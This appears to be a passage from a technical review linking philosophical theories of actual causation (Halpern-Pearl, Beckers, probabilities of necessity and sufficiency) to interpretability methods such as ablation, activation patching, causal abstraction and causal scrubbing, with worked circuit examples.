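Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects to how the Halpern-Pearl definitions developed. Pearl set out to formalize the NESS idea, but later revisions mostly responded to individual counterexamples. Beckers thinks this can't produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Beckers instead proposes defining sufficiency explicitly, and distinguishes three main degrees of strength.

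- *Weak*: in every context, setting X to x produces Y = y if everything else responds normally.
- *Strong*: setting X to x fixes the values of a whole network of variables N, which includes Y, in every context and whatever values the variables outside N take.
- *Direct*: setting X to x produces Y = y in every context, whatever values all the other variables take.

R = 1 is weakly but not strongly sufficient for Y = 1. It guarantees that Y = 1, but whether it does so through P or B depends on the value of P. A NESS test that uses weak sufficiency therefore can't distinguish Billy's throw from Suzy's, so Beckers rejects it.

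Under the definition Beckers prefers, X = x is a cause if it meets the following conditions. Together with some W at its actual values, X = x must be strongly sufficient for the effect along a network N. There must also be an alternative value x′ that, with the same W, is not sufficient for the effect along any part of N. As before, X must be minimal. Under this definition, each OR input is a cause by itself, and so is P, but R is not.

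| Definition | OR circuit | Backup circuit |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither input | Neither P nor R |
| Mackie's four claims | Neither input | P or not, depending on the description of the alternative |
| NESS with weak sufficiency | Each input alone | P, but also R |
| Halpern's modified definition | Both inputs, only together | P alone |
| Beckers's definition | Each input alone | P alone |

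Beckers also proves that Halpern's modified definition is equivalent to a version of NESS that uses the weakest kind of sufficiency, tested only in the actual context. This kind is trivially satisfied here because the actual outcome follows if X and W keep their actual values. Whether something counts as a cause under Halpern's definition therefore depends almost entirely on AC2, which tests necessity with some variables frozen.

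The three strengths of sufficiency help distinguish the experiments that interpretability researchers call tests of sufficiency. Denoising lets everything downstream of the restored component respond, so it tests weak sufficiency in a single context. Ablating the circuit's complement, meaning the rest of the model, is closer to a test of strong sufficiency. Let X be the prompt and N the circuit together with the model's output. Then X is strongly sufficient along N if no setting of the complement can change the output or any activation in the circuit. A faithfulness experiment tries one setting of the complement, or a sample of settings, and checks only the output.

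Halpern's and Beckers's definitions disagree about an example from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders a subordinate to shoot, both shoot at once, and either shot would kill. In symbols, Y = X OR D, where Y is the death and the subordinate's shot X copies the leader's shot D. Without D there would be no X either, and the victim would survive, so D is a but-for cause. Changing X while D is fixed makes no difference, and the pair isn't a minimal cause because D is already a cause by itself. Halpern's definition therefore doesn't count the subordinate's shot as even part of a cause, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". Beckers's definition counts both shots as causes.

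This arrangement can easily occur in transformers, because a head can write to the output directly and also activate a later head that writes the same thing. The smallest effective ablation includes only the first head, but a researcher who wants to know which heads wrote the answer should also include the second. Beckers's verdict is more useful for that purpose.

Beckers also argues that Halpern's definition gives less consistent results. Let Y = (X AND D) OR A, with all three inputs equal to 1. Under Halpern's definition, X is part of a cause if the inputs are independent or if A copies D, but not if D copies A. Under Beckers's definition, X is a cause in all three cases and stops being one only if D is 0.

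*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still describes a universal mathematical definition of actual causality as elusive, and notes that some philosophers now prefer to accept different definitions for different purposes.

### Degrees of responsibility

Calling every overdetermining component a cause hides how much redundancy there is. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility,

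1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the effect depends on the candidate. A variable that isn't a cause has degree 0. They start from the 2001 definition, which permits such changes.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six winning votes is critical, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has degree 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before a given vote becomes critical, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

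Each input has a degree of responsibility of 1 in an AND circuit and 1/2 in the OR circuit. In an experiment, k is the number of other components that must be altered before ablating a single component has an effect. If a behavior needs any six of eleven identical heads, ablating one head has no effect until five others have been ablated. Under Halpern's modified definition, the same model has 462 joint causes, one for each set of six heads.

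Suzy's degree of responsibility in the preemption case is 1/2, because Billy's throw has to be removed before the outcome depends on hers. Billy's degree is 0. But one could also hold Billy's rock at its actual value of not hitting, which would give Suzy a degree of 1 because nothing has been changed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains that her degree depends on whether the model allows Billy to throw accurately and still miss. Similarly, a primary component has degree 1 if freezing its backup is a legitimate intervention, and 1/2 if the experimenter has to cut off the backup's input instead.

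### What single ablations miss

Mueller applies the rock example to interpretability. If two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum, ablating either one barely changes the later neuron's activation, and a search that tests components one at a time will discard both. The two neurons can have different functions. For example, one might respond to geography and the other to politics, with both activating a neuron that predicts country names. They would look redundant on a narrow dataset, but more varied prompts could show that they respond to different things.

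Mueller predicts that in cases of preemption, simple ablation finds the primary component and misses the backup. This holds only when the backup compensates partially or the experimenter freezes it. If the backup compensates fully, as in the backup circuit, ablating the primary changes nothing either.

To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends testing sets of components, ablating active components, and injecting high activations into inactive ones. Injection can reveal dormant backups that denoising misses. In the backup circuit, for example, forcing B to 1 when P and R are 0 turns Y on. However, an injection shows what a component can do when forced on, and the model may never use it that way.

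### Dependence is not transitive

The second half of Mueller's argument concerns chains of dependence. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. Ducking depends on the boulder, and survival depends on ducking. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe without it. Halpern's modified definition gives the same result, because removing the boulder doesn't kill the hiker even if one holds the ducking fixed.

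A component can therefore be necessary for a second component, which is necessary for the output, without being necessary for the output itself. Mueller, citing Halpern, notes that this cannot happen in a chain from A through B to C if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C passes through B. Neither condition is likely to hold for single neurons or heads, since many components influence each one and information can flow around it. Every path from earlier to later layers does pass through the whole residual stream at a given layer, but that is too coarse a unit to explain much.

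Mueller gives an example from the language model Pythia-70M. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which included a layer 3 feature (a direction in the model's activations) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, because the study had kept only parts that affected the final logits. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the metric, the circuit included first-layer features for particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences.

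Including every local dependence of this kind would make circuits too large to understand. The new circuit already contained features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the dataset more than the behavior. Mueller suggests keeping some local dependences if the aim is to understand how the model computes, and requiring an effect on the output if the aim is to edit or prune the model.

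### Does the problem survive in continuous networks?

One of the two objections Mueller answers is that missing some components is acceptable when there are so many combinations to search. Mueller replies that the omissions aren't random, because if models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will keep missing the same kinds. This is a good reply to anyone drawing general conclusions from many circuits, but a weaker one to a researcher who needs only one working circuit.

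The other objection is that the rock examples treat causation as all or nothing, whereas activations and logits vary continuously. A redundant component would then show a small effect instead of none. Mueller replies that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which makes the result binary again. A calculation shows how large the gap can be. Let

B = σ(8A₁ + 8A₂ − 4),

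where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and both inputs are 1. Ablating one input to zero lowers B by 0.018, and ablating both lowers it by 0.982. A threshold of 0.05 would exclude both inputs even though B is almost entirely their doing.

How often this happens depends on how components' effects combine. Mueller concedes that the effects of several components in a neural network usually add up, in which case ablating one component at a time reveals its effect. When the paper appeared, researchers had found preemption in language models, in backup heads, but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination.

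The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in the IOI circuit in 2025 are some evidence of overdetermination. All the heads that feed such a gate are active in the clean run, so the case is closer to two rocks hitting a bottle together than to a backup that acts only when the first cause fails. But the evidence is more about the heads' effect on a later component than about their effect on the final answer, and the number of gates found varied with the search algorithm.

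Mueller also considers whether interpretability needs a different theory of causation and concludes that counterfactual theories are adequate if researchers interpret them correctly. The alternatives include descendants of Mackie's account, such as several by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther that deal explicitly with overdetermination. The choice between these and counterfactual theories may matter less than it seems. Andreas and Günther present their newest account as an alternative to counterfactual theories, but *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) argues that it is equivalent to one of their earlier accounts, based on minimal sufficient conditions, and that it can also be stated in equivalent counterfactual terms.

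## Is the claim about one input, the average input or every input?

Theories of actual causation apply to one event at a time, while most ablation studies report an average over many prompts. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt, and ablating a component lowers the average to 2. At least three situations could produce that result.

| Effect of the ablation | Average logit difference afterward | Prompts on which the answer flips |
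|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 on every prompt | 2 | 0% |
| Falls by 4 on a quarter of prompts, no change on the rest | 2 | 25% |
| Falls by 4 on half the prompts, rises by 2 on the other half | 2 | 50% |

If the behavior is giving the right answer, the component is necessary on none of the prompts, a quarter of them or half of them, depending on the row. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement, defines necessity and sufficiency by how much an intervention changes the expected gap in log probability between two continuations. Averages like this can't distinguish between the three rows.

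### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

In 1999, Pearl defined three probabilities that count individual cases instead. Let X be 1 if a component is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and let Y be 1 if the behavior occurs. For a given prompt, Y₁ is the value Y takes with the component intact, and Y₀ the value it takes with the component ablated. In the notation of Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, the probability of necessity (PN), the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of both (PNS) are

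PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0).

Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts both ways, with these results.

| Prompts | Behavior with the component intact | Behavior with the component ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | No |
| 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |

The behavior occurs on 90 prompts with the component intact, and ablation removes it on 60 of them, so PN is 60/90, or 0.67. The behavior is absent on 68 prompts with the component ablated, and restoring the component brings it back on 60 of them, so PS is 60/68, or 0.88. PNS is 60/100, or 0.60. The average effect is the difference between the two success rates, 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58.

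PNS and the average effect differ because of the two prompts on which the behavior occurs only without the component. They lower the average effect but not PNS:

average effect = PNS − P(Y₁ = 0 and Y₀ = 1).

The two are equal if there are no such prompts, a condition called monotonicity. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents this result, which goes back to Tian and Pearl. Monotonicity isn't a safe assumption for language models, since some heads, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, make the right answer less likely.

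Without it, the two success rates only give a range for PNS. Rates of 0.90 and 0.32 would also fit 58, 32, 10 and 0 prompts in the four rows, or 68, 22, 0 and 10. PNS could therefore be from 0.58 to 0.68, PN from 0.64 to 0.76 and PS from 0.85 to 1. This uncertainty is hard to avoid in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but an interpretability researcher can run the same prompt under both conditions and count the outcomes.

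PS is a much weaker kind of sufficiency than faithfulness. It measures the effect of restoring one component to an otherwise intact network, rather than what the component can do when everything else is ablated.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, measure something close to these probabilities in models that answer questions about images. To test necessity, they replace the part of the model's activations that represents a concept with its value for a plain grey image. To test sufficiency, they insert the original part into a run on the grey image. They score each example separately, then report how often each test succeeds and how often both do. Their joint rate isn't quite PNS, because PNS compares two versions of the same run, while their sufficiency test starts from a different image. A concept could fail that test because the grey image lacks other information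 the answer requires.

### Individual inputs behind a good average

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with the full model prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had a normalized faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit must have chosen the right one on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. On those prompts, ablating the rest of the model (the circuit's complement) corrects the answer, so the complement is necessary for the error.

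Errors are too rare to affect the average much. In one of the study's test sets, GPT-2 small made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. But rarity doesn't fully explain the problem. On a set of science questions, the language model Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the examples used for finding a circuit, and a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers also tend to win by smaller margins, so they are easier to flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, some of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the IOI gaps remained.

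The researchers then added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the IOI circuit. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on prompts the model answers correctly fell by only 0.41 percentage points. These heads help determine the model's answer on particular prompts, but a test based on average performance would give little reason to include them.

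*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for worst cases by measuring how far circuits' output probabilities diverged from the full model's on a million randomly sampled pairs of normal and corrupted inputs. For all three tasks it studied, the worst divergence was far above the mean.

A claim about every input is false if there is a single exception, and testing a sample can't prove that there are none. If 1,000 random prompts contain no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out exceptions requires a proof, which formal verification aims to provide.

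### Pearl's three levels of causal claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that patching experiments can't establish necessity. The argument relies on Pearl's three levels of causal claim, each of which requires stronger evidence than the one before.

| Level | Example of a question about an attention head |
|---|---|
| Association | Does the head's activation predict the model's answer? |
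| Intervention | Does overwriting the head's activation change the model's answers on average? |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would the answer have been different if the head's activation had been different? |

They place patching and ablation at the second level. If h is the model's internal state and S a set of components, a successful patching experiment shows that

E[p(y | do(h_S = h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)],

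where h̃_S is the replacement and E the average over prompts x. In other words, overwriting S is one way to shift the output. Joshi and colleagues conclude that patching identifies "only a sufficient (but not necessary) control handle". Necessity, they argue, is a third-level claim about a particular input x₀: ablating S would have changed the output on x₀.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Language models rated the strength of each claim and of its evidence, with some human checking. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, papers used patching results to say that a component "encodes" something. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

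*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) supports the distinction between control and necessity with a theorem. In one of the paper's constructions, the model's decision has a margin of 1. Removing any one component reduces the margin by 1/2, so no single ablation flips the decision, but patching in any one component's value from another input does. This is because a patch can add support for the other answer, whereas an ablation only removes support for the current one.

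### Can a researcher simply rerun the network?

The argument that interventions can't establish necessity is stronger for patients than for neural networks. Pearl's method computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened (*abduction*), change the variable in question (*action*), and work out the consequences under the same background conditions (*prediction*). *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 1995) gives the example of a firing squad in which Bob shoots if the captain orders it. To find out whether the prisoner would have survived if Bob hadn't fired, one keeps the captain's order, replaces the equation for Bob's shot with "Bob doesn't fire", and recomputes the rest.

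In a neural network, the prompt corresponds to the captain's order. McGrath and colleagues point out that a network's computation graph is already a causal graph with deterministic functions, so the input determines every internal value.

Joshi and colleagues consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activations from "The Colosseum is in". Patching layer 5 and reading off the answer computes this counterfactual, provided the researcher knows the prompt and the weights. Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. But when the prompt and weights are known, abduction has nothing left to infer, and running the network gives the prediction. If the model chooses its words at random,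 the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.

Joshi and colleagues ask, as an open question, when patching in transformers coincides with a counterfactual. The two coincide for a single prompt if the replacement is stated and the network is deterministic. Their objection still applies to studies that report only averages, and to claims about concepts such as honesty, because the code doesn't specify which activations represent those concepts.

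The researcher must also say what stays fixed. In the backup circuit from the previous section, ablating the primary component P leaves the output Y on if the backup B can respond, but turns Y off if the researcher freezes B at 0. Both results are correct because they answer different counterfactual questions.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses a third option. It changes the input rather than overwriting a neuron, and lets the unmodified network compute the result. This can reverse a conclusion about necessity. Suppose the same word in a prompt activates both inputs of an OR circuit, A₁ and A₂. Overwriting A₁ with 0 leaves A₂ on, so the output stays on. Removing the word turns off both A₁ and A₂, so the output turns off too. Changing the input keeps the activations consistent with each other, but it can't isolate what A₁ contributes.

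### Adding frozen variables to PNS

PN, PS and PNS also don't describe what happened inside the network. The 30 prompts on which the behavior survives ablation may include some where the component did nothing and others where it produced the behavior but a backup could replace it.

Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a bank that checks the credit of only 20% of women but 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. If she had been a man, she would have had a 4.5% chance of a loan, because 5% of men who fail the check get one anyway. If she had instead had good credit, she would have had an 18% chance, because the bank accepts 90% of women who pass. Her PNS is therefore 0.045 for gender and 0.18 for credit, and the average effects for women with bad credit are the same. Credit scores higher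 than gender on both measures, even though the bank never checked Alice's credit.

Their framework, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), combines PNS with Halpern's idea of holding some variables at their actual values. For an outcome with two possible values, the score of a candidate X is

PCI(X) = Σ weight(G, W) · P(Y keeps its actual value with G restored, and changes with G altered).

The sum covers every group G of candidate causes that includes X, combined with every group W of variables frozen at their actual values. The researcher chooses the weights. If X is the only candidate and nothing is frozen, PCI equals PNS. For Alice, freezing the variable "failed the credit check" in half of the comparisons gives gender a score of 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without any freezing, credit scores higher, at 0.240 compared with 0.210 for gender.

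The same calculation works for the backup circuit. Let the candidate groups be P, the backup's input R, and both together, with equal weights.

| Component | PNS | PCI with nothing frozen | PCI with B frozen half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| R | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Freezing B distinguishes the component that produced the output from the one that was only in reserve. R still scores 1/3 because altering P and R together turns Y off. If the researcher alters only one component at a time, R scores 0, which matches Halpern's verdict that R isn't a cause. The score therefore depends partly on the chosen weights, and a paper that reports the score should also report the weights.

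Urbaniak and colleagues also recommend against choosing replacement values based on the outcome to be explained, since that would be circular. Resample ablation meets this condition, but counterfactual patches don't, because the researcher picks an input whose correct answer is different.

PCI needs a complete causal model, which is a serious obstacle in most fields but not for neural networks, where the harder problem is the number of variables. With a limit of 60 minutes on inexpensive hardware, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables, while PCI's sampling method reached roughly 73 to 145. With 89 variables, it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time. GPT-2 small's 144 heads are therefore a borderline case, and its individual neurons are far too numerous. Urbaniak and colleagues apply PCI to examples such as an epidemic model and a system for valuing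 houses, but not to the components of a language model.

### Dividing PNS between paths

Kawakami and Tian instead divide PNS according to whether a cause acts through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In a network, X could be an early head and the mediator M a later one. A researcher could repeat the ablation on the 60 prompts where ablating X removes the behavior, this time with M frozen at its activation from the intact run. If the behavior stays absent on a prompt, X was necessary even without its influence on M, and the prompt counts toward the *natural direct* PNS. If the behavior returns, X's influence through M was enough, and the prompt counts toward the *natural indirect* PNS.

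If the behavior stays absent on 45 prompts and returns on 15, the direct part is 0.45 and the indirect part is 0.15. The two parts always add up to the total PNS, here 0.60, because each of the 60 prompts belongs to exactly one part. Average direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, which makes it hard to say what share of the total each represents. Kawakami and Tian need several assumptions to estimate the two parts from observational data, but a researcher who can rerun a network can count the prompts in each.

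This division can't reveal a component whose backup compensates fully. In the backup circuit, P's total PNS is 0, so both parts are 0 too. Kawakami and Tian's third measure, the *controlled direct* PNS, fixes the mediator at one chosen value in both runs:

P(Y = 1 with X intact and M = m, and Y = 0 with X ablated and M = m).

With B as the mediator and m = 0, this probability is 1 for P. Over a set of prompts, it is the share on which the output depends on a component when that component's backup can't respond.

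## What does causal abstraction count as necessary or sufficient?

The tests described so far measure how much of a behavior remains after an intervention. Causal abstraction also requires the researcher to predict which output the network will give afterward, using a *high-level model*, a simple algorithm that the network might be running. A part of the network is then necessary or sufficient for carrying one variable of that algorithm. It can be sufficient for this even if it couldn't produce the behavior alone.

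*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains causal abstraction with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. An *alignment* assigns each variable of this algorithm to a set of neurons, called a site. Suppose it assigns S to site L₁ and z to L₂.

The researcher tests the alignment with an interchange intervention, which copies the activations at a site from a run on a *source* input into a run on a *base* input. For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

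1. On the base, the high-level model gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.
2. On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9.
3. With S set to 9 and z left at 3, the high-level model gives 12.
4. The network passes for this pair if copying L₁ from the source run also makes it output 12.

An output of 15 would mean that L₁ also supplies z. The network can pass even if the activations at L₁ correlate with z, as long as later layers don't use that information. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs. If the outputs match for every pair, and the same is true of L₂, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

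### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. An alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping sites, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the high-level model ignores. It also includes a map τ that translates activations into values of the high-level variables. Let Lᵢ be the network after an intervention i on one or more whole sites, and let H_ω(i) be the high-level model after the corresponding intervention. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if

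τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i) for every intervention i that the alignment covers.

Trained networks seldom satisfy this exactly, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output.

The 2025 paper includes a hand-built network with an IIA of 1. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The alignment maps each check to four neurons in the first hidden layer. If the base is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the output is "false". Replacing the values of the second check's four neurons with their values from an input whose second pair is two triangles changes the output to "true", as the high-level model predicts. With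 81 possible inputs, the full test covers 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two.

In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right and partly matched the structure of the algorithm that generated the labels. A simpler model got 46% right and showed no such structure.

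An irrelevant site has an IIA above zero because swapping it leaves the base's output unchanged, which is correct whenever the high-level model predicts no change. In the addition example, two random inputs have the same x + y 6.7% of the time, so an irrelevant site aligned with S scores 6.7%. For a yes-or-no answer that the intervention should change half the time, an irrelevant site scores 50%.

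### How the two words translate

Suppose a network copies its input u, which is 0 or 1, to both A₁ and A₂. One version of the network outputs A₁ OR A₂, and the other outputs A₁ AND A₂. The high-level model has a single variable, V = u, and outputs V. The table shows what each version outputs after each swap.

| Site aligned with V | Base 0, source 1 (should give 1) | Base 1, source 0 (should give 0) | IIA over all four pairs |
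|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ in the OR circuit | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| A₁ in the AND circuit | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| A₁ and A₂ together, in either circuit | 1 | 0 | 100% |

If the run on 1 is the clean run, the first swap is denoising (the sufficiency test) and the second is noising (the necessity test). As before, A₁ passes only the sufficiency test in the OR circuit and only the necessity test in the AND circuit. The two cases have the same IIA because the score combines both directions. To show which test failed, researchers have to report the directions separately.

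A site with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% counts as both sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient to carry the variable because the source's activations at that site produce the predicted output. It is necessary in the sense that changing the site alone changes the output whenever the high-level model predicts a change, even though the rest of the network is still processing the base input.

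Both meanings are weaker than the ones used in ablation studies. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, while an interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running. In the network that compares shapes, the alignment puts the later hidden neurons in the leftover group, but the network can't give an answer without them. So the fact that a component is in the leftover group isn't evidence that it is unnecessary.

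A passing site may also include useless neurons. If A₁ and A₂ pass, they still pass with an added neuron that affects nothing. Adding neurons makes a site fail only if they carry other information that the network uses. For example, copying L₁ and L₂ together gives 15 instead of 12.

Under causal abstraction, a component whose output never varies can't count as necessary. One example is the earlier component that outputs 6 on every input, which looked necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. An interchange intervention replaces its 6 with another 6, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about steering, in which a researcher pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. Steering can change behavior through activations that are the same for every input, even though interchange interventions on them have no effect.

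### Mediation as a three-variable chain

Mediation analysis asks how much of an input's effect on the output passes through an intermediate site. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, define three effects of changing the input from x to x′. Let Y(x) be the output on x, and let Y(x; Z from x′) be the output on x when site Z has its activations from x′. Then

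total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x′) − Y(x′; Z from x)

direct effect = Y(x′) − Y(x; Z from x′).

Z is a complete mediator if the indirect effect equals the total effect, which means that Y(x′; Z from x) = Y(x). The output then depends on the input only through Z. The 2025 paper states that this is equivalent to a high-level model with the structure

input → Z → output

and no separate arrow from the input to the output. A complete mediator is therefore sufficient to carry everything about the input that affects the output. In a transformer, the whole residual stream between two layers is a complete mediator, but that reveals little about which components matter.

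The equality has to hold for every pair of inputs in both directions, as the AND circuit shows. When u changes from 0 to 1, the total effect and the indirect effect through A₁ are both 1, since setting A₁ back to 0 turns the output off. When u changes from 1 to 0, the total effect is −1 but the indirect effect is 0. So A₁ isn't a complete mediator, although testing only the first change would suggest it is.

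### A variable stored in two places

If a network stores a variable at two sites and uses both, neither site passes the test alone. Suppose the addition network stores x + y at two sites and averages them before adding z. With the same base and source as before, copying one site gives (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9, which is between the original output of 6 and the predicted 12. Copying both sites gives 12.

Mediation analysis shows that each site carries half of the effect. If the input changes from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), the total effect is 6, and the direct and indirect effects for either site are both 3. However, carrying half of the effect doesn't raise a site's IIA, which is 6.7%, the same as for an irrelevant site.

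The size of the error may not identify the cause either. If a site held only x, copying it would give 4 + 2 + 3, which is also 9. Using (4, 2, 6) as the source can distinguish the two cases, because copying a site that holds half of the sum then gives 7.5, while copying a site that holds x still gives 9.

In the OR circuit, even mediation analysis misses the effect. When u changes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0 for A₁, and likewise for A₂, because A₁ alone can turn the output on and so can the rest of the circuit.

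The remedy is to align the variable with both sites together, but more than one pair may work. In the backup circuit, suppose u sets both the primary P and the backup's input R. Aligning the variable with P alone gives an IIA of 75%, because the backup B takes over when the researcher changes P from 1 to 0. Aligning it with P and B together gives 100%. B is 0 on both inputs, so copying its value has the same effect as freezing it. Freezing B is also how Halpern's definition identifies P as a cause. But aligning the variable with P and R together also gives 100%, although R contributed nothing to the output in the intact network.

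Some backups don't interfere with an interchange intervention. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network that normally relies on modules M₁ and M₂ but has learned to use M₃ if M₂ is switched off. Setting M₂ to zero activates M₃, so M₂ looks irrelevant. Replacing M₂'s activation with its activation on another input leaves M₃ inactive, and performance falls.

### Ablation tests as abstractions

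Causal abstraction can also describe the ablation tests from earlier sections. Geiger and colleagues use a high-level model with an input, an output and a switch that records whether the researcher has performed the ablation. This model gives the network's ordinary output unless the switch is on, in which case the output depends on which test the model represents.

- For a test of sufficiency, the researcher ablates every connection outside the circuit, and the high-level model gives the original behavior.
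- For a test of necessity, the researcher ablates the component believed to carry a concept, and the high-level model gives a specified worse behavior, such as mislabeling pictures of dogs.

The high-level model is an exact abstraction if the network behaves as the model predicts. In both cases, the input and the switch each affect the output directly. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how, because no variable in the high-level model represents the concept.

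### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an algorithmic explanation by randomizing everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct. A hypothesis consists of the network's computational graph, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. In one example, the input has three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first is greater than 3, node B checks whether the second is, and node D is on if either check succeeds, while the third number and a node C don't matter. This hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement.

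- An important node can receive its activation from any input on which the interpretation gives that node the same value. For example, A can be swapped between inputs that start with 5 and 8, because both numbers are greater than 3.
- An unimportant input to a node can come from any example in the dataset. Node C can take any of its usual activations, and so can the part of A's input that carries the second number.

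The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. At each step, it draws a random replacement from those the hypothesis permits, then does the same for everything upstream of that replacement. The researcher compares the network's average performance before and after scrubbing. The published scores are scaled so that 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with the correct labels shuffled.

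Passing this test supports the claim that the information listed in the hypothesis is sufficient to preserve average performance while everything else varies at random. In the OR circuit with u equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is right 75% of the time if the hypothesis lists only A₁ as important, because A₂ then gets a random value. If the hypothesis lists both, the output is always right.

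Causal scrubbing can't detect a useless component that the hypothesis lists as important. Suppose node C affects nothing, and a researcher adds to the hypothesis the claim that C checks whether the third number is greater than 3. The algorithm will then swap C only between inputs that agree on this check. Performance doesn't change, so the expanded hypothesis passes if the original did. An interchange intervention would also copy C between inputs that disagree, but even that would show that C is useless only if the high-level model predicted a change in the output.

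Calling more components important generally reduces the number of permitted swaps and makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an extreme case in which a researcher rewrites the whole network as a lookup table from inputs to outputs, which reproduces the behavior but explains nothing about how the network works. According to the appendix, the method should check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is mechanistic. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the test won't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. To get evidence of necessity, a researcher has to remove each component from the list of important ones and rerun the test.

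Averaging can hide other errors. The appendix describes a neuron that represents two features, so each sometimes interferes with the other. Scrubbing takes the interference from random examples, which moves the errors to different inputs but leaves the average loss about the same. The method can therefore accept a hypothesis that doesn't explain why the network fails on particular inputs.

### How many explanations pass the same tests?

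*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search for every explanation of certain kinds. The first example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in many ways. One is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

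In one search, they deleted neurons and connections, kept every circuit that still computed XOR perfectly, and then looked for logic gates that could describe each remaining neuron. In another, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for sites where the algorithms' variables had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

| Search | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
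| Average number of logic-gate interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Perfect minimal alignments for the two algorithms | 159 |

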